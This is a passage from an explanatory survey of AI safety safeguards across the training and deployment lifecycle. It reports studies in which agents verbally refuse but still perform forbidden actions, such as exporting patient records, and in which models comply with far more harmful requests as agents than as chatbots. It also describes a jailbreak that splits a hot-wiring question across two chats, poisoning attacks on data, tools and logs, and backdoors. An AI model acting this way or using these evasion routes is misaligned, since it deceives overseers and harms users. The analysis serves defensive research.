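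Ecosystem monitoring is an unusual layer because most of its tools help detect problems more than they block them. A watermark on a fake video, for example, doesn't stop anyone from watching it. People can also remove or forge these marks with fairly simple edits, and the November update concludes that the defenses currently lag behind the attacks. Still, companies seem willing to work on this layer. A study cited in the update examined how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises, and found that they did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

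Societal resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing hospitals or utilities for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

Little is known about how much these measures reduce harm in ordinary use. The 2026 report names the limited evidence across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. It lists the real-world value of protections for open-weight models as an evidence gap and finds little concrete evidence for most resilience measures. The November update adds that it is too early to tell whether identity systems for AI agents will be practical at scale. Evidence is limited partly because companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and partly because developers replace models before anyone can collect systematic data on how the safeguards performed.

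### A car thief and a patient

Two cases show how unevenly the layers apply. A car thief might ask a chatbot how to hot-wire a car. Training will probably make the model refuse, and if it doesn't, a content filter may block the answer. So the thief opens two conversations. In one he asks how to reach the ignition switch on a car with a key cylinder, and in the other he asks which wires in such a switch need to touch.

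Bengio and colleagues use this pair of questions to illustrate a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Either question could come from a mechanic, so there is no obvious reason for the model to refuse or for the filter to block anything. A monitor that reads a user's whole history might connect the two conversations if the thief used one account. But Bengio and colleagues warn that some misuse is difficult to detect, and cite the same research on divided tasks. Ecosystem monitoring hardly helps, because the thief keeps the answers to himself and nobody will check them for a watermark.

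The remaining safeguards are outside the AI industry: an electronic immobilizer, a locked garage, and the police. For a biological attack, they would be controls on reagents and synthetic DNA. The writers composed the sample answers themselves, and they note that many current models resist most of the jailbreaks they list. The example therefore shows where a request can get past the safeguards, but not how often this happens.

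The second case, also based on an example in the 2026 report, has no attacker. A user asks whether warfarin, a blood thinner, would be appropriate for a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls. In the report's version, the model's answer includes both the risk of stroke without the drug and the risk of internal bleeding with it. Suppose the answer left out the risk of bleeding.

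Training on human feedback is the first safeguard that could have prevented this, but a rater without medical knowledge may have preferred short, confident answers. Adversarial training doesn't help because nobody is attacking the model. The content filter doesn't flag the exchange because both the question and the answer look like ordinary medical text. A chain-of-thought monitor might detect that the model never considered the patient's kidneys, but only if the written reasoning is faithful and the monitor checks for medical mistakes.

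A doctor who reads the answer is probably the best barrier, but even an experienced doctor needs time to evaluate it, and people tend to trust AI systems too much. If the woman asks the chatbot herself at home, no doctor checks the answer and almost no other barrier remains. Incident reporting could later reveal a pattern of such errors and help future patients.

Many of the monitoring safeguards look for recognizably dangerous content. The thief gets past the filter by disguising a harmful request, but the bad medical advice already looks ordinary, so fewer layers guard against this kind of honest mistake than the diagram suggests.

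### What the diagram leaves out

Bengio and colleagues write that defense in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks such as job losses. Jobs can be lost without any safeguard failing, as when a model replaces a team of translators because it translates well.

Other hazards bypass a layer of safeguards. A thief who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitors and then try to remove its safety training. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft, but the International AI Safety Report cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

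A drawing of slices also doesn't show their relative strength. The text describes it with adjectives and occasional numbers. These show that content filters are widely used and interpretability isn't, but they aren't enough to calculate how much safer a system becomes when a developer adds one to the other. That calculation would also require knowing whether the safeguards fail in the same situations, a question that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines.

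The text has somewhat more about cost, but gives no prices. Filters use extra computation every time the product runs. Cleaning a huge dataset is expensive and can lower its quality. Removing a capability costs the developer whatever customers would have paid for it. That is a serious objection to removing programming skill, which helps people both write software and attack it. Developers bear most of these costs, while many of the benefits go to everyone else.

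The most important omission from the four-layer drawing of November 2025 is responsibility. The drawing has no layer for the developer's organization, although the 2026 report defines defense in depth as a combination of technical, organizational and societal measures. The text covers the organization's role at length under risk management. By the end of 2025, at least 12 companies had published Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out how a company will test and restrict its most capable models. Many of the commitments have an if-then form, such as adding security measures and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

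These frameworks make people responsible for maintaining the safeguards, but only loosely. Most of the commitments are voluntary. Unlike safety rules in nuclear power or aviation, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a government summary of the November document, adds that outsiders have difficulty verifying the commitments. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

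Responsibility is also spread across data suppliers, cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms. Each has a chance to catch problems, but they share little information. In the example of the 250 poisoned documents, the website that hosted them, the company that collected them and the business that built a product on the finished model might each assume that checking was someone else's job.

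## Surveys that follow the training and deployment pipeline

Four surveys published between April 2025 and August 2026 sort published papers and known attacks by the steps of the pipeline that turns raw data into a working product. Their divisions of the pipeline range from five phases to 32 stages. All four borrow heavily from computer security, where analysis starts with what an attacker could do, so they are good at telling attacks apart but weaker on failures that nobody intended.

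### The full-stack survey

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, use "full stack" to mean the whole life of a language model, from the first data to the commercial product. They argue that earlier safety surveys usually covered a single phase, such as fine-tuning or deployment. Their own chapters follow this order:

1. data preparation
2. pretraining
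3. post-training, which they split into alignment (fitting the model to human preferences) and fine-tuning (improving it at particular tasks)
4. model editing, which changes specific knowledge in a trained model, and unlearning
5. deployment, first of plain models and then of agents with tools and memory
6. commercial use

The chapters on post-training and deployment sort the papers a second time into attacks, defenses and evaluations. Attacks include papers on new jailbreaks, defenses include papers on training models to resist them, and evaluations include papers on measuring how often the jailbreaks succeed.

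The data chapter doesn't fit the sequence. It covers the text for pretraining, the examples for fine-tuning and the ratings for alignment, which enter the process at different times, so data is a layer that several stages share. The pretraining chapter is mainly about filtering and augmenting data. Filtering therefore appears in both chapters, and counting methods by chapter would count it twice.

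The number of papers the survey covers is uncertain, because the abstract gives more than 900 and the introduction more than 800. Neither breaks the total down by stage. The introduction calls the review systematic but includes no search terms or selection rules, so the totals are little help in estimating how much work each stage receives.

Surveys give only indirect evidence about which stages are neglected. Wang and colleagues compare 25 earlier surveys. Roughly a quarter cover data, and about as few cover pretraining or model editing, while around two-thirds cover fine-tuning and three-quarters cover deployment. But a stage that few surveys cover may still have plenty of papers. The directions that Wang and colleagues call promising don't show which stages are neglected either, since they include both model editing, which few of the earlier surveys cover, and agents, which many cover.

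### Three later schemes

Foundjem and colleagues, whose framework also sorts threats by layer, start with 19 stages, from defining the problem to retiring the model. They group these into five phases for analysis, but report results for seven and draw a diagram with nine. The differences matter because testing, which has two of the 19 stages but none of the five phases, is one of the most heavily targeted phases in the results.

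*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight stages. Four of them concern the running application, meaning the model together with the documents it can search, its memory, its tools and the people who maintain it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include these stages because the same harmful sentence may do nothing in an isolated chatbot but a lot of damage in an agent that can write to a database.

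*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list of stages. It starts a new stage wherever there is an important change in who could attack, what they could reach, or what access they would need. For example, it separates signing a model from packaging it because a thief who obtains the signing key can make a tampered model look genuine.

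The table matches the stages by what happens in them, since the names differ.

| Period | Wang and colleagues | Foundjem and colleagues, five phases | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, eight stages | Batzolis and colleagues, 32 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data preparation | Data preparation | Data collection and curation | Sourcing, preprocessing, versioning, annotation, synthetic data, provenance |
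| Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Acquisition, pretraining |
| Post-training | Alignment and fine-tuning; editing and unlearning | Fine-tuning; alignment | Post-training alignment | Supervised fine-tuning, alignment, optimization |
| Testing | Within other chapters | – | – | Evaluation, red-teaming |
| Packaging and distribution | – | – | Packaging and supply chain | Packaging, signing, registry, distribution, dependencies, updates, list of components |
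| Operation | Deployment of models and agents | Deployment and inference | Retrieval and memory; prompting and inference; tools and agents | Serving, inference, orchestration, vector store, retrieval, output filtering, feedback collection, multi-model systems, input validation, agent permissions |
| Upkeep and retirement | Commercial use | – | Deployment and maintenance | Monitoring, decommissioning |

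Batzolis and colleagues group their stages into four layers: six stages for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and 12 for the application. They add 12 operational functions, such as cost management, and nine categories of governance, for a total of 53 units. They admit that this is a lot to keep track of and suggest that organizations begin with the four layers.

Their claim that none of the frameworks they surveyed treats 13 of the 32 stages as separate stages is also too strong. In their own comparison, they list two European frameworks as covering decommissioning, and the 19-stage list from Foundjem and colleagues, published eight months earlier, already had separate stages for annotation, alignment, red-teaming and decommissioning. Batzolis and colleagues do say that their rule for drawing boundaries is a heuristic and that they derived the stages by analysis, not measurement.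 Another team could apply the same rule and arrive at 25 stages or 40.

Even the longest list of stages omits a developer's own use of a finished model before release. Batzolis and colleagues go straight from signing and red-teaming to distribution. They consider insiders, but mainly as people who might corrupt training data or ratings.

### Five kinds of poisoning

The best argument for sorting by stage comes from the word "poisoning", which all four groups use. It means tampering with something a model learns from or relies on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the word alone is not enough, because attackers can poison very different things.

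Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails and issue refunds, and somebody wants refunds they aren't owed. The table shows five kinds of tampering that could get them those refunds, with defenses that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend against each.

| Target | What the attacker does | Who could do it | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Publishes web pages that teach the model to approve any request containing a code phrase | Anyone whose pages the developer collects | Records of where data came from, removal of duplicates, scans for poisoned text |
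| Feedback data | Gives high ratings to answers that grant suspicious refunds | A person who rates answers for the developer | Audits of the ratings, repeated safety tests after each update |
| Retrieved documents | Adds a false refund policy to the files that the assistant searches | Anyone who can add a file | Approved sources, filters on search results, labels for untrusted text |
| Tool descriptions | Rewrites the text that explains when to use the refund tool | A supplier of the tool, or someone who breaks into its systems | Signed tools, narrow permissions, human approval of large payments |
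| Monitoring logs | Deletes or forges the records of the refunds | An employee with access to the logs | Separation of duties, access control |

Tampering with the pretraining or feedback data changes the model's weights. A false policy document or tool description can mislead the assistant without changing the weights, so searching them for a backdoor wouldn't reveal it. Forged logs don't affect the assistant's behavior, but they make the shop less likely to notice a problem.

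A poisoned model is also harder to repair. Its developer may have to retrain or withdraw it, whereas the shop can delete a false document in a minute. Wang and colleagues cite research in which poisoning as little as 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that persisted through extensive fine-tuning. The later finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size suggests that an attacker needs even less.

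Batzolis and colleagues divide the second row further. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from sample requests paired with good answers, and the people who prepare the pairs could slip in malicious instructions. In alignment, people rank competing answers, and developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate the rankings. An attacker at this stage could mislabel the rankings or plant a backdoor in the reward model, and an audit of the sample answers would miss both.

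Poisoned retrieved documents and poisoned tool descriptions both do their harm while the product is in use, so a strict timeline would put them in the same place. They differ in which part of the system the attacker changes. The eight "stages" of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore mix stages with layers. This is untidy, but it lets them match each kind of poisoning to a defense.

Attacks also cross from one stage to another. If the shop sends customers' comments back to the developer as training material, a dishonest customer can influence the next version of the model without touching the original data. Batzolis and colleagues include this feedback loop in their diagram but not as a separate stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a chain in which a malicious document affects a search, slants a summary, triggers a tool and then hides the evidence in a report. Each defense along the way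 may work well when tested alone but fail against the whole chain. They conclude that researchers should test combinations of defenses, which a list of papers under separate stages doesn't encourage.

### The meaning of the counts

Foundjem and colleagues offer the most detailed counts by stage. They took 26 attack scenarios from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the MITRE Corporation maintains, 12 from the AI Incident Database, and 55 from the research literature. They then marked which of 13 attacker tactics, such as reconnaissance or stealing data, apply to each of seven phases. Adding up the marks gives these totals:

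| Phase | Tactics that apply, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Data collection | 8 |
| Preprocessing | 5 |
| Feature engineering (choosing which properties of the data the model uses) | 5 |
| Training | 10 |
| Testing | 11 |
| Inference (running the trained model) | 11 |
| Monitoring | 3 |

They conclude that testing, inference and training are the most affected phases and deserve priority. The totals only weakly support that advice, because they count kinds of tactic and so give one that attackers use every day the same weight as one tried once. The assignment to phases also relied partly on phrases in the ATLAS descriptions, such as "testing the model", which might sometimes refer to the attacker's own tests. The paper's abstract names pretraining and inference as the phases that the dominant attacks hit hardest, and doesn't mention testing.

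The low number for monitoring is also hard to interpret. Attackers may have little use for that phase, or researchers may seldom study it, though forged logs are at least one reason to do so.

Access probably explains some of the pattern. The most common attacker in these scenarios has no inside knowledge of the model and can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Researchers can study such attacks with an ordinary customer account, which isn't true of attacks on pretraining. A large number of papers about jailbreaks may therefore reflect how easy the experiments are to run.

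Foundjem and colleagues recognize a similar problem when they compare models. People report more attacks on popular models simply because more people use them, so the researchers divide each count by a measure of popularity based on downloads and citations. A group of small models based on BERT, an older language model, has 37 recorded attacks, against 218 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After the adjustment, the figures are 195 and 237, and the BERT group moves from fifth place to second. The researchers don't adjust the totals by phase, and it's not obvious what they would divide them by.

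Batzolis and colleagues match 33 provisions from the EU's AI Act, NIST's guidance and an international management standard to the layers of their model. Eleven concern data and model development, and the other 22 apply at or after the handover to distribution. They classify ten of the 11 early provisions as shaping decisions, such as which data to use, and all 22 later ones as producing evidence, such as logs and incident reports. They infer that regulators see least of the stage when developers make the choices that are hardest to reverse.

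That is plausible, but the numbers are not quite consistent. The 11 early provisions include two of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, summarizing the training data and adversarial testing. Elsewhere in the paper, Batzolis and colleagues say these duties produce evidence and do not shape decisions, so at most nine of the 11 belong in the decision-shaping group. They acknowledge that other analysts might assign some provisions differently.

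None of these figures measures how much harm a defense prevents. A hundred papers on one stage could all describe attacks that still work, and one simple precaution, such as refusing an agent permission to make payments, might prevent more damage than all of them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose judging a deployed system by its exposure, the feasibility of an attack, the possible impact, the maturity of its defenses, and whether the organization could later reconstruct what happened. They write this as R = f(E, F, I, D, O) but never define f, so the equation is a checklist, though still more useful than a count of papers. They rate a public chatbot without tools as a medium priority and an agent with access to email, a calendar and a browser as a high one, although both could run on the same model.

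### Failures without an attacker

Much of the bias toward attackers comes from how researchers collect their cases. The 55 literature threats in Foundjem and colleagues come from 300 papers drawn at random from 4,820 search results. The sample has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, but only for estimates about those 4,820 papers. The search required security terms, such as "threat" or "vulnerability", together with named attacks such as data poisoning, so a paper about a model that learned the wrong thing from clean data had little chance of appearing.

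They filtered the AI Incident Database in a similar way. The database records biased decisions and safety-critical errors as well as attacks, but they searched it for words like "attack". The search returned 254 results, of which 18 matched known attacker tactics and 12 remained after they removed duplicates. One of the 12 is a demonstration that three small stickers at an intersection could make a Tesla on Autopilot swerve into the wrong lane. The search would probably have missed the same swerve if worn paint had caused it. Another is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, though they could not name a target model for it.

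In such a scheme, an accidental failure such as reward hacking can end up described as an attack. Reward hacking in its usual sense needs no attacker, as with the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. Foundjem and colleagues use the similar term "reward-model hacking" for an attack in which an adversary poisons the ratings. That threat is real, but defenses against it would not fix the robot's behavior, because its designers gave it exactly the reward they intended.

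Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. They distinguish active poisoning from "passive contamination", such as private information or outdated facts that developers collect unintentionally. They warn that harmless fine-tuning for a specialist task can weaken a model's safety training, because the new training rewards the model for complying with requests. They also list reward hacking in their table of vulnerabilities, but don't return to it when they discuss post-training.

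Their classification still assumes an opponent. They record five facts about each paper: the lifecycle stage, the security objective, the attacker's capability, the mechanism of attack and the layer of defense. The attacker's capability and the mechanism of attack don't apply to accidents. They also describe seven kinds of attacker, from an ordinary user to an insider, but have no comparable list of the ways a system can go wrong by itself.

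The full-stack survey has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues discuss toxic text and private details that a model absorbs during pretraining, neither of which requires an attacker. But when they divide a chapter into attacks, defenses and evaluations, accidental failures have no obvious heading. Measurements of such a failure could go under evaluations, but its cause would not belong with jailbreaks and backdoors under attacks.

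Batzolis and colleagues separate two activities only when the possible attackers, their targets or their access differ. Under this rule, they would not separate two training steps that expose the same material to the same people, even if only one of the steps tends to produce a flattering model. They also mention accidental problems, such as the decline in quality when models train repeatedly on text from other models, but these don't affect how they separate activities.

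How much this bias matters in practice depends on the stage. Many defenses for a running product work whether or not anyone means harm. Narrow permissions limit an agent that has misunderstood its instructions as well as one that an attacker has hijacked, and a safety test after each update can catch both malicious and careless changes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend professional oversight of important medical recommendations, which could catch honest mistakes as well as planted ones.

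Earlier in the pipeline, tampering and goal misgeneralization need different methods. Records of where data came from, signatures on the finished model, and scans for poisoned text help a developer detect tampering. They do not protect against goal misgeneralization, in which the training feedback is correct but the model learns an unintended goal anyway.

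## Model or system: where the boundary is drawn

How a safeguard is classified depends on what counts as the AI system. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons in the caption to its 2025 Venn diagram. If the system is the language model alone, the filter is a control placed around it, but if the system includes the filter, adding the filter is part of designing the system.

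By the document's definitions, the filter falls in Area 3 (control) in the first case and Area 2 (development) in the second. The caption instead gives Area 2 and Area 1. Area 1 is risk assessment, and a filter that blocks a question doesn't assess risk. The sentence just before the example is about the overlap between Areas 2 and 3, so both numbers in the caption are almost certainly one too low, perhaps because an earlier draft numbered the areas differently.

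The glossary defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components "such as user interfaces or content filters", which would put the filter under development. The 2026 edition keeps this definition but drops the diagram and discusses filters under control. It describes development as work before deployment and control as work afterward, which doesn't help much in classifying a filter that engineers build before release and run after it.

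Where the boundary is drawn also affects how widely a test result applies. If safety is a property of the trained network, a developer can test the network once and rely on the result in every product, but if it depends on the surrounding software and the people who use it, each new product needs its own test.

### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that researchers usually can't judge whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people a malicious attachment or a link to a malicious web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harm comes from the attachment or web page, which the model writing the email has no access to, so developers can't make the model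 refuse every phishing email without making it refuse to write emails altogether.

This argument would hold even if better training prevented jailbreaks. In the phishing case, the model follows its rules and the attacker supplies the harmful context separately. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation could have a model that never writes a false sentence summarize true news stories, then present them misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

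Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defenses against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can check the link in a phishing email, which the model never saw. A company that hosts a model can also review an account after hundreds of requests, which reveal much more than one does. But they admitted that no reliable evidence showed how well this monitoring worked, because companies disclosed so little about it.

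The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias, accidents and reward hacking. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed sexual images of non-consenting adults as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for a model to refuse all nudity, because users lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. A refusal can therefore work without context if people can do without the whole category.

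Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Given the exceptions above, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. The two sides still disagree about what share of safety measures belongs at each level, and neither offers numbers that would settle it.

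Narayanan and Kapoor played down the help that models give would-be bioterrorists, saying that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. Several developers have since reported that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. This weakens their example more than their argument, because a question about keeping cells alive still looks like ordinary biology.

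AI agents challenge the argument more directly. A chatbot has only what the user types, but an agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake web page and sends out the link has the context that the argument assumes is missing. There is therefore more reason to expect the agent to refuse. An attacker could still divide the work among several agents, or use one only for the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why companies might prefer to test the model alone. If a company finds its model giving dangerous answers, it can train the model to stop. But if it builds the most powerful hacking tool it can around the model, it might discover a danger that training can't fix, and would then have to withhold the model or release it knowing the danger. Companies are better off not running such tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead them and use them as early warnings of what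 attackers will soon be able to do.

### Three layers of evaluation

System safety, a branch of engineering long used in aviation and nuclear power, has a similar starting point. Its practitioners study how components, people and organizations interact, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, an opinion piece on the site of AlgoSoc (2023), a research program on algorithms in society, used this approach to criticize the governments' focus on "frontier models". It called the assumptions behind that focus faulty and dangerous, and compared the summit to "safety washing".

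Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned this concern into a scheme for testing. They divide evaluations into three layers, and they say that a risk such as misinformation needs all three:

- Capability evaluation tests the technical parts in isolation. For misinformation, a researcher might measure how often the model makes false claims.
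- Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system. Do they believe the false claims, and does it matter who they are or why they asked?
- Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on society, the economy or the environment, some of which appear only at scale. An example is a change in how far people trust the news.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarizes the scheme, describes capability tests as early indicators of harm but not sufficient evidence of it. The model in the disinformation example would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Conversely, a model that often makes mistakes may do little harm if its users check everything.

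These layers are progressively wider tests, not layers of defense, and the scheme doesn't determine where the bioweapons filter belongs. Because the filter is a technical part, testing it together with the model would still be capability evaluation. Weidinger and colleagues draw their main boundary between the technology and its users, whereas the Singapore caption concerns a boundary within the technology.

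### Two lines of defense

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. It proposes two lines of defense against misalignment, in which a model's aims differ from those its developers intended, one at the model level and one at the system level. Model-level measures try to produce an aligned model, for example through robust training and "amplified oversight", in which people get help from AI in judging a model's work. System-level measures, such as monitoring and access control, limit harm "even if the model is misaligned".

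System-level measures have to work without the model's cooperation. A server that rejects the agent's password qualifies, as long as the agent can't change the server's settings. A log that the agent writes about its own actions doesn't qualify, because a misaligned agent could leave things out.

The model-level measures depend on the system in turn. Safety training lasts only as long as nobody alters the weights, so it relies on the security around them, which an open-weight model doesn't have. Good training also keeps the monitors' workload manageable. A person can investigate every alarm if an agent attempts something forbidden once a month, but not if it does so every minute.

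DeepMind arranges its defenses against misuse differently. They aim to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Safety measures in the model are just one of these defenses, alongside security, access restrictions and monitoring. This makes sense because a misused model may be doing exactly what its user wants. DeepMind's paper and the system-view essay therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, while DeepMind puts the model first for misalignment.

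*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) considers whether either level could be enough alone. It accepts that better models can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model can be expensive and make a product less useful. But if the model is the only barrier, permission to act depends on how the model interprets a request. The paper suggests that the model should reason and plan while independent software decides which actions it may carry out. For this to provide a guarantee, the software needs an explicit policy, every action has to pass through the software, and somebody has to specify which components people must trust. Nobody yet has a good way to check a policy written by a model.

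The opposite worry is that a capable agent will escape whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that past failures of confinement don't prove that confinement can't work. That is true but not very reassuring, because system-level defenses matter most when a model is both misaligned and highly capable, which is also when they are most likely to fail.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives a more practical reason for using both. If an attacker poisons the material that an agent reads, as with the shop's false refund policy, checks on the agent's actions can't fully undo the damage. The checks are still needed when the agent reads carefully, since it can plan badly from accurate information.

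### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

The software that turns a model into an agent is called a scaffold or harness. If the boundary between the model and this software were only a matter of labels, a model that refused a request in chat would also refuse it when it had tools. Several groups have tested this by giving the same model similar requests in both settings.

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot with a web-browsing agent built on the same safety-trained model. The chatbot followed none of the malicious requests, and the agent followed 46.6%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes this figure as the share of requests the agent did not deny, so it may include tasks the agent started but never finished. The survey also reports an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which GPT-4o complied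 with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, without any special attack.

Chiang and colleagues then added and removed parts of the agent and identified three main factors behind the difference. The software put the user's goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from a developer. It asked for one action at a time, so the model could lose track of the overall plan. It also kept showing the model new web pages and a record of its earlier actions. The experiment used imitation websites, and the researchers suspected that a model might be more lenient if it recognized them as fake. In that case, 46.6% would overestimate the rate on real websites.

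These were older models, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs across areas such as medicine, finance and law. They looked for runs in which a model refused in words but carried out the forbidden action. In one, the model said it had to follow data protection rules while it requested patient records and exported a document. They found 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the models to check that every action was authorized. If all of these came from the jailbreak scenarios, that is about 5% of some 4,500 runs. The rate can be misleading by itself, since a model that never refuses would score zero.

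Switching the system prompt from the most cautious wording to the most permissive changed the share of runs without a forbidden action by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. The system prompt isn't part of the weights, and the business that deploys a model often writes it. A few sentences in that prompt can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

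Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the difference more carefully in five open-weight models. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one for ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and extra pressure to comply. Half the sets were harmful, which gave each model 384 harmful requests in each form. A program checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as changing a grade without authorization. The main measure covers only requests that the model had refused in chat:

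Divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When it had tools and no extra pressure, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so its divergence was 52%. The last column below shows the divergence when the system prompt contained explicit safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, all system prompts | Divergence, with safety reminders |
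|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama look equally safe in chat but differ by a factor of more than two with tools. Command R has the lowest divergence, mainly because it rarely uses tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

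The prompts for models with tools named specific tools, while the chat prompts didn't mention tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The harness was also minimal, without memory or planning, so the results may not carry over to commercial agents.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found a pattern of activity that was stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and that earlier research had linked to refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls fairly well, with the pattern weaker in an unsafe case than in a safe one 76% to 86% of the time. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped using the tool rather than switching to a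 safe call. So the failure has a cause within the model that interpretability can partly detect, even though testing the model only in chat wouldn't reveal it.

Some scaffolds reduce a model's safety much more than others. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. On average, two scaffolds lowered the safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several agents. The third, called map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, sends each to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

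Part of that drop seems to come from the benchmarks' question format. When the map-reduce software split up a multiple-choice question, it usually lost the answer options, so the copies treated it as an open question. Gringras found that switching between the two formats could change a safety score by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. The effect of map-reduce also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with map-reduce, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Opus 4.6 had also helped to build the test software, which could have introduced a bias, but the overall result for map-reduce held up when Opus 4.6 was excluded.

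These results are compatible with the others because Gringras tested what a model says, using benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, while the studies that found large gaps tested whether a model would do something harmful when it had the means. Tools may therefore matter more than scaffolding as such. Either way, there is no standard way to convert a chatbot's safety score into an agent's, so each configuration has to be tested.

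### One safeguard on both sides of the boundary

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a safeguard that could go on either side of the boundary: a program that checks each tool call against a set of rules, blocks forbidden calls and removes personal details from what the tools return. They ran the models without the program, with it only monitoring, and with it enforcing the rules. They recorded what each model attempted before the program could block anything, so they could score the same run at both the model and system levels.

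| | Boundary around the model | Boundary around the model and the program |
|---|---|---|
| Area in the 2025 Singapore Consensus | Control | Development |
| What counts as a failure | The model attempts a forbidden call | Personal information gets out |
| Effect of enforcing the rules | No detectable change | Fewer leaks in all six models |
| Where a map might show a gap | Development, since the model still makes the attempts | Control, since the program is now part of the design |

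A funder might pay for better training after seeing a map with the boundary around the model, but might pay for monitoring of the finished product if the map had the boundary around the whole system.

Which boundary is more useful depends on who is asking. A hospital that buys the complete product mainly needs to know whether patients' records leak. A company that wants to put the same model into a different product should look at the attempts, because the program may not come with the model.

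Wherever the boundary is drawn, an attacker may still get past the program by splitting up the task, because the program checks one call at a time. The car thief did this with his question. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research by Li and colleagues in which such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

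## Filtering pretraining data: one method across the stages

People who download an open-weight model can run it without the program that checks its tool calls or any other safeguard in the surrounding software. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore has to build some protection into the model itself, and filtering the pretraining data does this before training begins. The method fills a single cell on a grid of stages and layers, but testing whether it works involves most of the lifecycle stages.

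### Making a model ignorant on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public tests of filtering. The researchers wanted a model to learn ordinary biology but little that would help someone build a biological weapon.

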